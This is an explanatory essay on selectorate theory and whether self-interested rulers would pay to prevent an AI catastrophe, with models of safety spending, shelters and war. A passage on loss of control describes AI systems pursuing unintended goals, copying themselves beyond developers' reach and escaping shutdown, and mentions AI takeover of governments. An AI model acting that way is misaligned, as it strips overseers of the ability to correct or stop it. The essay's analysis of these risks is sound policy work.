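# Would rulers guard against an AI catastrophe that would kill them too? Selectorate theory and the ruler's own survival

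## Selectorate theory and why rulers with few supporters neglect public goods

Selectorate theory is an explanation of why some governments serve their people and others rob them. The political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set it out at length in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). They assume that leaders want to keep their jobs, and argue that what leaders do depends on how many people's support they need. A president who needs millions of votes does best by providing things that benefit millions. A dictator who needs a few dozen generals and officials can pay them directly, and has little reason to spend money on clinics or flood warnings for everyone else.

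Many AI researchers think advanced AI could one day kill everyone or permanently take power from all human governments. Preventing this would benefit every person alive, so selectorate theory suggests that a dictator would tend to neglect it. But if AI killed everyone, the dictator and his generals would die too. Whether that is enough to make him careful depends on how he calculates his own interests.

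### Who keeps a leader in office

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, divide a country into nested groups. The largest is everyone who lives there. The selectorate, S, is the people who have some say in choosing the leader and could become essential supporters. The winning coalition, W, is the members of the selectorate whose support a leader must keep to stay in office. S and W also stand for the number of people in each group. A small-coalition ruler is a leader with a small W, and most dictators fit this description.

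In the United States, the selectorate is everyone entitled to vote. A president's winning coalition is the tens of millions of people whose votes carry enough states to win the Electoral College.

Iraq under Saddam Hussein was at the other end of the scale. He depended on a circle of senior figures in the ruling Baath party and the security forces, and many more people were ready to replace them. He became president on July 16, 1979. Six days later he told a meeting of the government's leading members that he had discovered a plot, and named 68 supposed conspirators one at a time. Armed guards escorted them out, and the regime later executed 22 of them. Those still seated began to cheer. Hussein had the meeting filmed and sent the video around the country. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith note that the plot was probably fictional, and use the episode to show how a leader can shrink his coalition.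 He has to do it without warning, because supporters who see a purge coming will desert him first.

A selectorate can also be small. A talk on the theory for Harvard Growth Lab's *#DevTalks* uses the Saudi royal family as its example.

Leaders keep their supporters with two kinds of reward. Private goods, such as money, posts, licences and permission to take bribes, go only to members of the winning coalition. Public goods reach everyone, whether or not they support the leader. They include public health and, according to Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, free speech, a free press and open government.

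### How a leader and a challenger bid for support

The model is a contest that repeats without end. In each round an incumbent faces a challenger, and each of them offers a package: g units of public goods, and z units of private goods for every member of his coalition. A unit of public goods costs p, however many people enjoy it. A unit of private goods costs 1 for each person who receives it, so the bill for the whole coalition is Wz. The package therefore costs

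pg + Wz

and a good part of the theory is already in that sum. Each extra supporter makes private goods more expensive for the leader and leaves the price of public goods where it was.

A supporter values the package at v(g) + u(z). Both v and u increase with the amount provided, but each additional unit adds less value than the one before. Someone outside the coalition gets only v(g).

The challenger needs a coalition of size W that includes at least one of the incumbent's supporters, and a single defection is enough to bring the incumbent down. His best offer is therefore the entire budget, split between public goods (ĝ) and private goods (ẑ) in whatever way a supporter would like most.

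His difficulty is that he can promise this only for the first round. Leaders have people they like and trust, perhaps because of a shared region, religion or school, and Bueno de Mesquita and Smith assume that nobody knows a challenger's favourites until he is in office. Once there, he rebuilds the coalition around them. Any given member of the selectorate has a W/S chance of being among them. A defector thus gets ẑ at once and after that only a W/S chance of private goods, while the incumbent's current supporters already know that they are in. The incumbent survives as long as

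v(g) + u(z) + [δ/(1 − δ)](1 − W/S)u(z) ≥ v(ĝ) + u(ẑ)

where δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight supporters give to the next round compared with this one.

The long term on the left is the loyalty effect, which measures the future private goods that a defector should expect to lose. If W/S is tiny, a defector will almost certainly never get back into the inner circle, so the term is large. The incumbent can then offer much less than the challenger without losing any supporters, and he keeps whatever he does not have to spend. If W/S is close to 1, the term almost vanishes and he has to nearly match the challenger's offer.

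Hussein's meeting is hard to reconcile with the assumption that an incumbent's supporters are safe. In *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited*, Zeilberger (2024) considers the opposite extreme, in which supporters are as unsure of their place under the incumbent as under a challenger. The loyalty effect then disappears, and the incumbent has to spend everything. In *Political Life Cycles*, a newer version of the theory by Melnick and two of its originators, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, the leader finds out only gradually whom he trusts and replaces the others as he goes. Their example is Kim Jong Un, who removed his uncle, Jang Song-thaek, about a year after consolidating power, although his uncle had helped him do so. A package still costs pg + Wz in that version.

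### A worked example

Suppose that supporters value goods by their square roots, so that a package is worth √g + √z, and that the budget is a fixed sum R. (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith use the same square roots. They also let public goods raise tax revenue, which is left out for the moment.)

The best split is the one at which the last dollar spent on public goods pleases a supporter exactly as much as the last dollar spent on private goods. A dollar of public goods adds 1/(2p√g) to his satisfaction and a dollar of private goods adds 1/(2W√z). Setting the two equal gives p√g = W√z, or z = (p/W)²g. Spending on public goods is pg and spending on private goods is Wz, which now comes to p²g/W. The public share of all spending is then

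pg / (pg + p²g/W) = W/(W + p)

If a unit of public goods costs 10,000 times as much as a unit of private goods for one person (p = 10,000), a leader with 100 essential supporters devotes 100/10,100 of his spending, or about 1%, to public goods. A leader with 10 million essential supporters devotes 99.9%. The difference comes entirely from the size of the coalition, since both leaders have the same motives and face the same prices.

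The price of public goods, p, matters as much as the size of the coalition. If p were 100, the leader with 100 supporters would spend half his money on public goods. So even in this theory, a dictator buys protection for everyone when it is cheap enough.

The formula gives the public share of what a leader spends, which may be only part of his budget. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's version, the loyalty effect lets the incumbent offer the same mix of public and private goods as the challenger but less of both. The table applies this to a budget of $1 billion, with p = 10,000 and δ = 0.5.

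| | Needs 100 supporters from a selectorate of 1 million | Needs 10 million supporters from a selectorate of 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger's offer: public goods | $9.9 million | $999 million |
| Challenger's offer: private goods per supporter | $9.9 million | 10 cents |
| Incumbent's spending on public goods | $2.5 million | $998 million |
| Incumbent's private goods per supporter | $2.5 million | 10 cents |
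| Left for the incumbent | $747 million | $1 million |

The dictator in the first column keeps three quarters of the budget and spends a quarter of one percent of it on public goods. His supporters stay with him even though a challenger offers each of them four times as much, because they would receive the larger sum once and then almost certainly lose their place. A king who needs the support of 100 members of a royal family of 200 keeps less, about $553 million, because his supporters would have an even chance of a place under the next king.

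Zeilberger's version predicts even less spending on public goods. The leader also takes into account that promising private goods in later rounds keeps supporters loyal, while promising public goods does not, since a defector would still enjoy those under any other leader. With the numbers in the first column, this cuts the public share of the dictator's spending from about 1% to about 0.25%.

Adding taxes back to the model gives the ruler a reason to provide more public goods, because healthy, educated people who can move around produce more, and he taxes what they produce. In Zeilberger's example, a unit of public goods costs 200 and the leader needs 300 supporters out of 10,000. He provides 352 units of public goods and 43 units of private goods per supporter, and keeps about a fifth of his revenue. Without the loyalty effect, he would provide 602 and 52 and keep nothing. (The paper swaps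 the discount factor and the tax rate; its results fit a discount factor of 0.5 and a tax rate of 0.55.) With the same numbers, a leader who needed no supporters would still buy about 189 units of public goods, purely for the extra tax. This is one reason why dictatorships build railways and schools, and why the 1% figure is too bleak a forecast for any real country. It exaggerates the neglect of public goods that pay for themselves, but is a better guide for those that bring the ruler no revenue.

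Some public goods, such as a free press and freedom of assembly, make people more productive but also help them organise a revolt, so Bueno de Mesquita and Smith add a revolutionary to the model. A leader who faces a serious threat of revolt can appease the public with more public goods, or cut them so that a revolt is less likely to succeed. In their numerical example, the threat is serious when the coalition has between 39 and 662 members. Leaders with fewer than 494 supporters prefer to cut, and those with more prefer to appease. A ruler with oil money or foreign aid loses less by cutting public goods, since he depends less on his people's work.

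### What the leader wants

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith assume that a leader wants first to gain and keep office and, if he can do that, to have personal control of as much government money as possible. Melnick and colleagues add a third motive, a preference for having people he likes around him.

In the 2008 model, the leader's payoff is the money left after he pays for public goods (g) and private goods (z). It doesn't include his own enjoyment of the public goods. Clean water or a flood wall matters to him only if it keeps supporters loyal, raises revenue or prevents a revolt. His subjects' deaths matter only to the extent that they threaten his hold on power.

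In this literature, "survival" means staying in office. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith remark that a leader who falls may lose much more than his job, but the model has no term for whether he lives or dies. Melnick and colleagues account for what happens to a supporter whom the leader drops, which can range from losing some income to being sent to the gulag or executed, but they have no term for an event that kills the leader and his supporters together.

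Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2018) come closer in an extension of the theory, *Political Loyalty and Leader Health*, which examines how chronic illness changes a leader's chance of being deposed, especially where the coalition is small. Failing health is a political problem in their account because future private goods are worth little if the leader promising them may die before he can deliver them. This is still different from studying a leader who spends money to stay alive.

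The omission matters a great deal for a danger that the ruler cannot escape. It matters less for schools or corruption, where he can often avoid the harm himself. For example, he can neglect the schools and send his own children abroad.

### How well the theory has held up

*The Logic of Political Survival* (2003) tests the theory's predictions on many outcomes, including economic growth, literacy, public health and civil liberties, and reports that coalition size explains nearly all of them. One well-known result is that people in countries with the largest coalitions could expect to live about 13.5 years longer than people in countries with the smallest.

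Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, found a serious flaw in those tests. Countries with large coalitions are mostly democracies (the two measures correlate at about 0.8), so the effect of coalition size has to be separated from that of democracy in general, usually by putting both into the same regression. The book instead predicted each country's democracy score from W and S, then used only the leftover part as its control. Everything that coalition size and democracy have in common therefore counted as an effect of coalition size. Clarke and Stone show algebraically that the estimate for W is exactly what it would be if democracy were left out of the regression.

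When they put the real democracy and income figures back in, much of the support disappeared. Of 70 estimates, 28 lost statistical significance and five more became significant in the opposite direction. The original method had exaggerated 64 of the 70 effects. Its estimate for life expectancy was more than four times too large, and the corrected gap is roughly three years. Its estimate for illiteracy was about three times too large. Moving from the smallest coalition to the largest was associated with a rise in government spending of 2.3 percent of national income in the original regression, but a fall of 4.5 percent in the corrected one. A few effects, including those on the number of doctors and on measles immunity, were stronger than the book had reported.

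Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2008) conceded the point about method. In *Retesting Selectorate Theory*, they ran new tests that did not use the leftovers and controlled for the parts of democracy that are separate from coalition size (W). W had a significant effect in the predicted direction on 28 of 31 public and private goods, and for 25 of the 31 it explained more of the variation than the rest of democracy did. The dispute is therefore largely about what to control for. Clarke and Stone hold constant a country's whole democracy score, while Morrow and colleagues hold constant only the parts that do not belong to W. Because the need for many supporters is a large part of what makes a country democratic, no choice of controls will satisfy both sides.

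Other critics have challenged different predictions. Ryan Kennedy (2009) examined how W and W/S relate to how long leaders stay in office, in a study that the course notes *Selectorate theory* discuss. Philip Arena and Nicholas Nicoletti (2014) addressed the theory's explanation of why democracies rarely fight each other, which treats victory in war as a public good.

For a question about dictators, the measurement of W is a bigger worry than the choice of controls. The tests use a five-value index instead of a count of supporters. A country gets one point for each of four features: a civilian government, a chief executive who did not inherit office or win it in a rigged vote, open recruitment to the top post, and competitive parties. A military dictator who answers to nobody and a junta of 20 officers can get the same score. The index is also so close to the measure of W/S (they correlate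 at 0.99) that the data cannot separate the cost of paying a large coalition from the loyalty effect. When Clarke and Stone tried a different measure of W/S, they got two significant results in favour of the theory, ten against it and 17 that were not significant.

In *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, Gallagher and Hanson (2015) take the same criticism further. They argue that when no working rules govern succession, it is often unclear who belongs to the selectorate or the winning coalition. They call the theory "a blunt instrument" for understanding authoritarian rule.

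The tests in the 2008 article are narrower. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith studied how freedoms and access to information changed over five years when unrest was growing, using data from 108 countries between 1972 and 1994. In the smallest-coalition countries, extra oil income or aid worth 10% of the economy went with a fall in both of about a fifth of a standard deviation. In large-coalition countries it made no difference. The results were similar when they replaced W with an ordinary democracy score. That makes the pattern more believable, but it doesn't show that coalition size is the cause.

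The public-goods prediction holds as a fairly rough rule. Governments that answer to many people tend to provide more for the public than governments that answer to few, and Melnick and colleagues cite several independent studies with the same finding. The gap is smaller than the 2003 book claimed, and some of it probably comes from other features of democracy. There is little evidence for differences among dictatorships, such as between a ruler with 20 essential supporters and one with 2,000. The formula W/(W + p) is best read as a clear statement of an incentive, and nobody has measured p.

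### Loss of control and AI catastrophe

Loss of control means that AI systems act against the wishes of the people in charge, who can no longer stop or correct them. It could begin with a system that has learned a goal its developers did not intend. Normally they would switch it off and retrain it. They lose control if, for example, the system has copied itself to computers they cannot reach, or if it runs so much of the economy or the army that switching it off would do too much harm. A small-scale loss of control may do little damage before someone cuts the power.

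An AI catastrophe is an AI-caused disaster on the scale of mass death, human extinction or the permanent loss of human power. It could happen because people lose control of very capable systems, or because a group deliberately misuses AI, for example to design a virus that kills hundreds of millions of people. By contrast, a dictator who replaced soldiers and officials with obedient AI would still be in charge, but he would need fewer human supporters, so his W would fall.

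Extinction-level risk is the chance of the worst of these outcomes, in which everyone dies. In the model, reducing that risk is a public good with price p, and a ruler with 100 supporters would spend almost nothing on it if he had no personal stake in the result.

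## The argument that a ruler's own life is reason enough to prevent catastrophe

Real dictators do have a personal stake in avoiding extinction, and some people conclude that even the most selfish ruler has reason to guard against it. Their argument runs like this:

1. A ruler wants to stay alive and in power.
2. An AI catastrophe would kill him or end his rule, and he could not escape it.
3. He understands this while there is still time to act.
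4. He can make the catastrophe much less likely, by controlling what people build in his own country and by bargaining with other governments or threatening them.
5. The extra safety is worth more to him than it costs him.
6. Therefore he will pay for it, however few supporters he needs.

Few people would dispute that rulers want to live. It is harder to establish that they would therefore make the sacrifices needed to prevent a catastrophe. Someone can value his life above everything else he has and still refuse to give something up for a small reduction in his risk of death, as people do when they choose a cheaper car over a safer one.

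### Who has made the argument

Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, says he put the argument to Chinese leaders in person. He travelled to China at the end of May 2023 and met the foreign minister on May 30, according to The Washington Times (2023). In July he discussed the trip online with two members of the US Congress, Mike Gallagher and Ro Khanna. He said he had warned senior leaders that a digital superintelligence, an AI much more capable than any human, could usurp the Communist Party's power. He thought the warning had an effect because "no government wants to find itself unseated by a digital superintelligence", as quoted in the South China Morning Post.

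In Musk's version, the Party loses power to an AI, whether or not anyone dies. Losing power is what leaders in selectorate theory most want to avoid. A ruler can hold off human rivals by keeping his supporters well paid, but that would not help against an AI that needs no supporters.

The account of the meetings is Musk's own, and TechSpot reports that he admitted to "some vested interests" in China, including Tesla's factory in Shanghai, which had built its millionth car by August 2022. Gallagher was less impressed with the Party and thought it more likely to use AI to suppress speech and religion. China published rules for generative AI in July 2023, but it had released a draft in April, before Musk's trip.

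Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, makes the argument about governments in general. MIT Sloan reported an early version, in which he said that we are "all in the same boat" and ought to be able to cooperate. He later pointed out in a podcast interview, One Decision's *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025), that the Soviet Union and the United States worked together to prevent nuclear war at the height of the Cold War. That same month he told Jin and Qian (2025), in *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*, that any country that found a way to stop AI from taking over would gladly share it.

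Hinton told Zhao (2025), in the interview *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, that governments' interests conflict over cyberattacks, fake videos and autonomous weapons, and that they will all want the smartest AI. But he said "none of the governments wants" AI itself to take over. He proposed that each country set up a research institute with access to its own best AI. The institutes would test ways of making an AI not want to take control, and share what worked without revealing how the AI was built. He doubted that the United States would join while Donald Trump was president. He had more hope for China, where many of the leaders trained as engineers and might understand the danger better.

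In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and they want governments to ban it. In an online supplement, *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, they answer the objection that some countries would cheat. They write that leaders who understood the danger would sign a treaty and help enforce it "out of fear for their own lives". Their example is North Korea, which broke international law to build nuclear weapons but has not used them on its enemies.

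They also consider a leader who never comes to believe in the danger. If the United States, China, Russia and other powers made it clear that they would treat any attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to their own lives, he would have a personal reason to fear attack even if he did not fear AI. The argument would then no longer require him to understand AI, though it would still require the leaders making the threat to understand it.

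Both arguments rely on rulers' fear, but Hinton asks rulers to give up much less than Yudkowsky and Soares do. He thinks research on keeping an AI benevolent is largely separate from research on making it smarter, so a government can share its safety results without falling behind. He sees no chance of stopping AI development, because AI has so many good uses and because other countries could not monitor it without access to every server. Yudkowsky and Soares ask rulers to give up superintelligence altogether, and they justify this large sacrifice by arguing that the alternative is close to certain death.

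Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the odds matter. They write that some state might be reckless enough to try AI if its government believed there was a 95 percent chance of gaining great wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. Jin and Qian report that Hinton puts the chance of human extinction within three decades at 10 to 20 percent. His estimate is much closer to that gamble than to the near-certainty of extinction that Yudkowsky and Soares think would stop a state.

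### How much safety he would buy

The argument implies that the ruler will pay for safety, but not how much of it he will pay for. We can work that out with a simple model.

Let s be the amount he spends on preventing a catastrophe, and q(s) the probability of catastrophe that remains. His personal stake, V, is the value in dollars of everything he would lose: his life, his office and his wealth. His expected loss is q(s)V. The money also costs him something, because a ruler in selectorate theory keeps whatever he doesn't have to spend. He therefore chooses s to make this sum as small as possible:

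q(s)V + s

The ruler keeps spending until the last dollar reduces his expected loss by exactly one dollar, or −q′(s)V = 1. The number of supporters, W, does not appear in this condition because his own death matters to him directly.

To get numbers, suppose that the probability of catastrophe is 10 percent if he does nothing, and that spending reduces it according to

q(s) = 0.1·exp(−s/k), with k = $1 billion

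Under this formula, every $2.3 billion cuts the remaining risk to a tenth of what it was. The slope of the curve, −q′(s), equals q(s)/k, so the ruler stops when q(s)V/k = 1. The residual risk, meaning the chance of catastrophe that he knowingly leaves in place, is then

q = k/V

and his spending is k·ln(0.1V/k). A ruler whose personal stake is $100 billion spends $2.3 billion and leaves a risk of 1 percent.

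Now suppose that he rules 1.4 billion people who each value their own life at $1 million. Together they have $1,400 trillion at stake. If they could decide collectively, they would spend about $11.8 billion and leave a risk of about 7 in 10 million. The table shows how the result changes with the size of the stake.

| Whose stake counts | Size of the stake | Spending on safety | Risk left | Expected deaths among 1.4 billion people |
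|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler | $10 billion | Nothing | 10% | 140 million |
| Ruler | $100 billion | $2.3 billion | 1% | 14 million |
| Ruler | $1 trillion | $4.6 billion | 0.1% | 1.4 million |
| All 1.4 billion citizens | $1,400 trillion | $11.8 billion | 0.00007% | 1,000 |

The ruler with $100 billion at stake cuts the danger by nine tenths, even though he cares about no one else. But he declines to spend another $9.5 billion, which would save nearly 14 million lives in expectation, at about $680 each. He would choose what his citizens would choose only if he valued his own life and office at more than ten times the yearly output of the world economy.

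Under this formula, the starting risk doesn't affect how much risk the ruler finally accepts. If it were 50 percent instead of 10, he would spend $3.9 billion and still stop at 1 percent. Convincing him that the danger is greater would make him spend more, but he wouldn't aim for a lower final risk.

The price of safety matters much more. If k were $10 billion, the ruler with $100 billion at stake would only break even on the first dollar he spent. He would therefore spend nothing and accept the full 10 percent risk, while his citizens would want to spend about $95 billion. Self-interest sets a minimum level of caution for a ruler, but that minimum can be zero. No one knows the real value of k, or whether risk falls so smoothly with spending.

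W can also affect V. The dictator in the earlier worked example kept three quarters of his budget, which makes his office more valuable to him. *A Simple Political Economy of Relations among Democracies and Autocracies* (2013) makes a similar comparison about war: citizens who lose one face higher taxes, which is a smaller loss than an autocrat suffers if he loses office completely. For a ruler whose successors would jail or kill him, losing power can be as bad as dying. A small coalition can thus make a ruler care more about disasters that would end his rule and less about other disasters.

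### Olson's bandits and the privileged group

The idea that a selfish ruler will provide some public goods is older than selectorate theory. The economist Mancur Olson compared rulers with bandits. A roving bandit takes everything and moves on, so nobody in his path has a reason to produce much. A bandit who settles down and takes a regular share does better if his subjects prosper, so he keeps order and protects them from other bandits. In 1993, Olson gave the example of Feng Yuxiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who used his army to suppress theft and defeated a large band of roving bandits. Feng's subjects apparently preferred him to the roving bandits.

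Olson called the settled ruler's share in his country's prosperity an encompassing interest. In 1996, he and Martin McGuire worked out how much a ruler with such an interest would spend on public goods. A ruler who collects half of all extra income in taxes pays the full cost of a public good and receives half of what it adds to the economy. He therefore stops spending when the last dollar raises national income by two dollars, or by ten dollars if his share is a tenth.

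The same rule explains the shortfall in the AI example. A ruler can stand to lose everything and still have a far from encompassing interest, because Olson's calculation depends on his share of the total loss. This ruler's $100 billion is only one part in 14,000 of what his citizens stand to lose. When he stops spending, one more dollar would still spare them $14,000 in expected losses.

In his earlier book *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), Olson argued that people in a large group usually fail to pay for things that benefit all of them, because each hopes that others will pay. The exception is what he called a privileged group, in which one member gains so much that he would rather buy the good alone than go without it. In the example, a country is a privileged group if its ruler has more than $10 billion at stake, and its people then get some protection from AI without having to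 organise, vote or protest. But Olson expected such a group to get too little of the good, since the member who pays has no reason to count the others' gains.

The problem returns when several rulers face the same danger, because each can wait for another to pay for safety. Suppose ten rulers each have $100 billion at stake, and money spent on safety by any one of them protects all ten. If they decide separately, they leave a 1 percent risk, the same as a single ruler would, because once the risk is that low none of them gains by spending another dollar. If they agreed to share the cost, each would pay about $460 million and together they would cut the risk to 0.1 percent. Fear of death would give these rulers a reason to sign a treaty, but they would still need the treaty to reach that lower risk.

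### What selfish people should pay

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) asks what people would pay to protect their own lives from AI if they cared nothing about future generations. He starts with the value of about $10 million that US agencies put on a life when they set safety rules. Avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is then worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the country's yearly output per person of about $85,000. For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of a year's output while trying to avoid Covid-19, which had a death rate of around 0.3 percent.

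Jones's model has the same structure as the ruler's problem. A typical person divides his income between consumption and safety so that the last dollar spent on each is worth the same to him. The risk falls exponentially with spending, as it does above, but part of it remains however much people spend. In his main case, the risk is 1 percent over ten years, money can remove at most half of it, and spending a whole year's output would remove half of the removable part. He finds that people should spend 15.8 percent of output every year for the decade, which would reduce the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averages 8.1 percent, and it is zero in a third of them. In an interview for Stanford's business school (Gilson 2026), Jones recommended spending at least 1 percent of US output, or more than $310 billion a year.

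These percentages are hard to reconcile with his starting figure. If removing the whole 1 percent risk is worth $100,000 to a person, they should pay at most about 12 percent of yearly output per head for ten years. In the model, they pay 15.8 percent to remove a third of that risk. The cause seems to be a mismatch of units that counts ten years of forgone spending as only one. With that corrected, the first dollar in the main case buys about 40 cents' worth of safety, and the best amount to spend is zero. But the result depends heavily on the size of the risk. If it were 10 percent, the low end of Hinton's range, the first dollar would buy about $4 worth of safety.

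The $100,000 figure does not depend on the model, and it shows how strong ordinary self-interest is when combined across a population. Some 340 million Americans would be willing to pay a total of about $34 trillion to avoid a 1 percent risk. A ruler with $100 billion at stake would pay $1 billion to avoid the same risk. Jones can add up the whole population because he assumes that everyone contributes equally, which people usually fail to do unless a government makes them. A dictator can make them pay, but he has to consider only his own life when deciding whether to do so.

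The model also helps estimate V, which is otherwise a guess. Jones assumes that the value a person places on an extra dollar falls with the square of their consumption. Someone who consumes 100 times as much as the average American would therefore care one ten-thousandth as much about an extra dollar. He would give up roughly 10,000 times as many dollars for the same small improvement in his chance of living, so the value of his life would be about $100 billion instead of $10 million. This calculation applies the formula far beyond the people whose choices it describes, but it suggests that $100 billion is a reasonable figure for a very rich ruler.

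Safety spending may not be able to remove all of the risk. If money could remove only half of the ruler's 10 percent risk, he would spend $1.6 billion and still face a 6 percent risk. To avoid the rest, he would have to keep anyone from building the dangerous system. Jones does not consider that choice because he assumes that AI will be developed, but Yudkowsky and Soares want rulers to make it.

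Suppose that a ruler can build a system which will add B to what he has if it works, and cost him his whole stake V if it doesn't. With a probability of catastrophe q, he builds it if

(1 − q)B > qV

At a 5 percent risk, a prize of one nineteenth of his stake is enough to make the gamble worth the risk, or about $5.3 billion for the ruler with $100 billion. At 20 percent the prize has to be a quarter of his stake, or $25 billion, and at 95 percent it has to be 19 times his stake, or $1.9 trillion. Fear for his life can therefore stop a ruler almost regardless of the prize if he accepts Yudkowsky and Soares's odds. If he accepts Hinton's estimate, whether fear stops him depends on how much he expects to gain from AI.

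### The coalition's lives and the selectorate theory of war

The ruler's supporters would die in a catastrophe as well, and he has to keep them content. Selectorate theorists' account of war, the disaster they have studied most closely, shows what the supporters' fear might add to his own. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (1999) argue in *An Institutional Explanation of the Democratic Peace* that democratic leaders facing a war are more willing than autocrats to put extra resources into winning it. Democratic leaders have large coalitions and depend on successful policies to stay in office, whereas an autocrat with a small coalition can lose a war and still pay his supporters.

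The reasoning comes down to an inequality. A leader at war has a reserve of money, R. In the simplest version he can either spend it on the war and win, or divide it among his W supporters and lose. Dividing it gives each of them R/W. His supporters prefer the extra effort if

value of victory to each supporter > R/W

If a leader shares out a $500 million reserve instead of spending it on a war, each supporter gets $5 million in a coalition of 100 but $50 in a coalition of 10 million. If victory is worth $1,000 to each supporter, the leader with the large coalition fights harder, and the dictator with the small one shares out the money.

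War damage can shift the threshold. If supporters suffer it only when their leader makes the extra effort, victory must be worth R/W plus the damage. If the effort spares them damage, perhaps because the enemy sees that it cannot win and stops fighting, the threshold falls below R/W by the amount spared. A larger coalition makes extra effort more likely in both cases.

When defeat means death for every supporter, the defence effort saves each supporter's life. At Jones's figure of $10 million per life, that is worth more than the $5 million each would get from the dictator's reserve, so even a coalition of 100 wants the money spent on defence. The hopeful argument about the ruler's own survival therefore also applies to his generals.

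The argument weakens when spending the reserve would only reduce the risk of death. If it lowers that risk by 10 percentage points, the reduction is worth $1 million to a small-coalition supporter who values his life at $10 million, so he would rather have the $5 million bribe. He would prefer safety only if he valued his life at more than $50 million, as a rich general might. For a supporter in the large coalition, the threshold is only $500. Fear of death brings a small coalition much closer to wanting what a large one wants, but each of its members still gives up a bribe 100,000 times as large.

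The theory's four originators tested its predictions about war on up to about 140 states between 1816 and 1993. In wars that did not end quickly, democracies tried harder than autocracies to win, and they demobilised much more slowly afterwards. Leaders with large coalitions also tended to stay out of wars unless the odds were overwhelmingly in their favour. The readiness of leaders with small coalitions to fight did not depend on their chances of winning.

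Selectorate theory's originators argue that autocrats go to war without much regard for the odds because defeat removes them from office less often than it removes democrats. If they are right, these leaders were taking risks that they could expect to survive, so their wars are weak evidence that they would be careless with AI that could kill them. The originators allow that an autocrat may try harder if it becomes evident that his chances of staying in power are materially worse than they seemed when the war began. They expect this to be fairly rare, again because defeated autocrats so often keep their jobs.

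In an AI catastrophe, the wartime exception would apply to every ruler, since none could lose to such an AI and stay in power. But the exception depends on the autocrat noticing that his position has worsened, and wars give him plenty of signs, such as lost battles and deserting troops. The exception is also a deduction from the theory. The findings on war effort compare democracies with autocracies in general, and do not measure how much harder a frightened autocrat tries.

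### Why the gap between regimes narrows without closing

Democratic leaders would die too, so if a personal stake makes a dictator more cautious, it also makes them more cautious to some degree. They also have to answer to millions of people who want to live.

The safety formula can combine the two motives. A supporter who feels safer will accept a smaller reward, so a leader in the model can treat his supporters' stakes almost as his own. Suppose a dictator has 100 supporters who each value their lives at $100 million, and a democratic leader has 10 million who each value theirs at $1 million. Each leader has a personal stake of $100 billion, and the other numbers are the same as before.

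| | 100 supporters | 10 million supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters' combined stake | $10 billion | $10 trillion |
| Risk left if the leader ignores his own life | 10% | 0.01% |
| Risk left if he counts it | 0.9% | 0.01% |
| Spending if he counts it | $2.4 billion | $6.9 billion |

Without a personal stake, the dictator spends nothing on prevention and accepts 1,000 times as much risk as the democratic leader. A personal stake reduces this to about 90 times. Counting the democratic leader's own life barely changes the result, because his supporters' lives already count for 100 times more. The dictator would need a personal stake of about $10 trillion to accept as little risk as the democratic leader.

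The real gap could be smaller than the table suggests. *Selectorate theory, the democratic peace, and public goods provision* (Arena and Nicoletti 2014) shows that some of the theory's predictions depend on unusual modelling choices. Without those choices, the theory does not clearly predict that leaders with large coalitions will rely on public goods to stay in office. They may rely more on club goods, which are shared within a group but withheld from outsiders. A leader could then win elections with benefits for his own party's voters and spend less on protection for everyone.

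The table also depends on voters recognising the danger and rewarding a leader who reduces it. If they ignore it, an elected leader gains nothing politically by protecting them and has only the same motive as the dictator. A dictator with more to lose from the end of his rule could then be more careful than the elected leader.

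## Whether rulers can save themselves alone: storms, epidemics and kinds of AI catastrophe

The ruler in these calculations can protect himself only by making the catastrophe less likely for everyone. In most real dangers he can also protect himself separately, for example by leaving a city before a flood arrives or shutting himself away with his own doctors during an epidemic. Separability is how far a ruler can protect himself and his coalition without protecting everyone else. Dirty tap water is highly separable because he can drink bottled water, while an asteroid big enough to kill everyone would not be separable at all.

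A shared danger gives a selfish ruler a reason to protect the public only if he cannot protect himself more cheaply.

### What a shelter is worth

It is easy to add a shelter to the model of safety spending. Suppose it costs c and would save a share σ of the ruler's personal stake, V, if the catastrophe happened. He would then lose only (1 − σ)V, so he chooses his spending on prevention, s, to make this sum as small as possible:

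q(s)(1 − σ)V + s + c

A ruler with a shelter stops spending on prevention when the risk has fallen to k/[(1 − σ)V]. Without one, he would continue until it fell to k/V, which is lower. The table again uses $100 billion at stake, a starting risk of 10 percent, and k = $1 billion.

| Share of his stake that the shelter saves | Spending on prevention | Risk left for everyone | Most he would pay for the shelter |
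|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2.3 billion | 1% | Nothing |
| 50% | $1.6 billion | 2% | $0.7 billion |
| 90% | Nothing | 10% | $2.3 billion |
| 99% | Nothing | 10% | $3.2 billion |

A ruler with a good shelter behaves like a ruler with much less to lose. If the shelter saves 90 percent of his stake, he has only $10 billion at risk, and even the first dollar of prevention no longer brings him a gain. He therefore spends nothing on it, and his subjects face a 10 percent risk instead of 1 percent. They would be worse off even if he got the shelter for free.

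Cheap prevention makes a shelter less attractive. If k were $100 million, the ruler could cut the risk to 0.1 percent for $460 million. Even a perfect shelter would then be worth only about $560 million to him, so he might not build one.

A shelter that saved 90 percent of everything he has would also be hard to build, because V includes his office and wealth as well as his life. If he survived in a bunker but his army and taxpayers did not, he would no longer be a ruler.

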